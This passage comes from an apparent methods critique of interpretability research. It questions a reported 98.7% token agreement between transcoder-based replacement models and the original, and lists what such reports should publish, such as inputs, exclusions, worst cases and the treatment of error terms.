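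"98.7% of tokens" means 148 of 150 prompts, with one token scored in each. The true rate of changed tokens could therefore be as high as about 4%, or higher if several prompts come from the same conversation. Without a result for the model with its MLP blocks deleted, a reader can't tell how much these predictions depend on those blocks.

The inputs therefore support this statement: "At the first content word of 150 short memory prompts, the 0.6-billion-parameter replacement model chose the same top token as the original 148 times, with the treatment of error terms unstated." They don't rule out a poor decomposition. If error terms were included, the agreement is almost no evidence about the quality of the transcoders. Even without error terms, a different mechanism could produce matching outputs.

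The choice of transcoder can change the size of a measured effect. In another of the paper's experiments, on Gemma 3 4B, switching to a different version of the transcoders reduced the effects of the three feature groups from 0.29, 0.41 and 0.33 to 0.20, 0.34 and 0.22. This is a reason for caution about the finding on the smallest Qwen model, which depends on effects being too small to detect. The Gemma 3 1B result is better support, because different transcoders gave a similar pattern there. Training a second set of transcoders for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and repeating the search would test the explanation more directly than the agreement figure does.

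### What to publish

Most of the uncertainty about that claim comes from missing details that would take a few lines to supply. A report on a replacement component should include:

- The exact component, with its weights if possible, and the number of versions the team tried. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. Even with a million features each, a pair had only about 22,000 closely matching features.
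- The test inputs, or a recipe that lets someone else draw a similar sample: the sources, templates, sampling rules and random seed. A recipe may be the better choice for jailbreaks that still work, and for sealed prompts that the team wants to use again.
- Every exclusion, with the number of inputs or positions removed and the reason. If the replacement can run on the excluded cases, the report should give their results separately.
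- For each stratum, the planned and actual number of inputs, how many are independent, the number over tolerance and the upper bound. An overall average needs the weights behind it.
- The worst inputs in full, with both models' outputs, listing those from random samples separately from those found by search.
- The search's permitted set, methods, number of runs, stopping rule and positive controls. If the tester steered sampling towards suspected failures and still reports an average, Asiaee asks for the rule that steered it and the share of samples it controlled.
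- The treatment of the error term, of attention and of special positions such as the first token. A result with error terms should appear beside the result for the same inputs without them.
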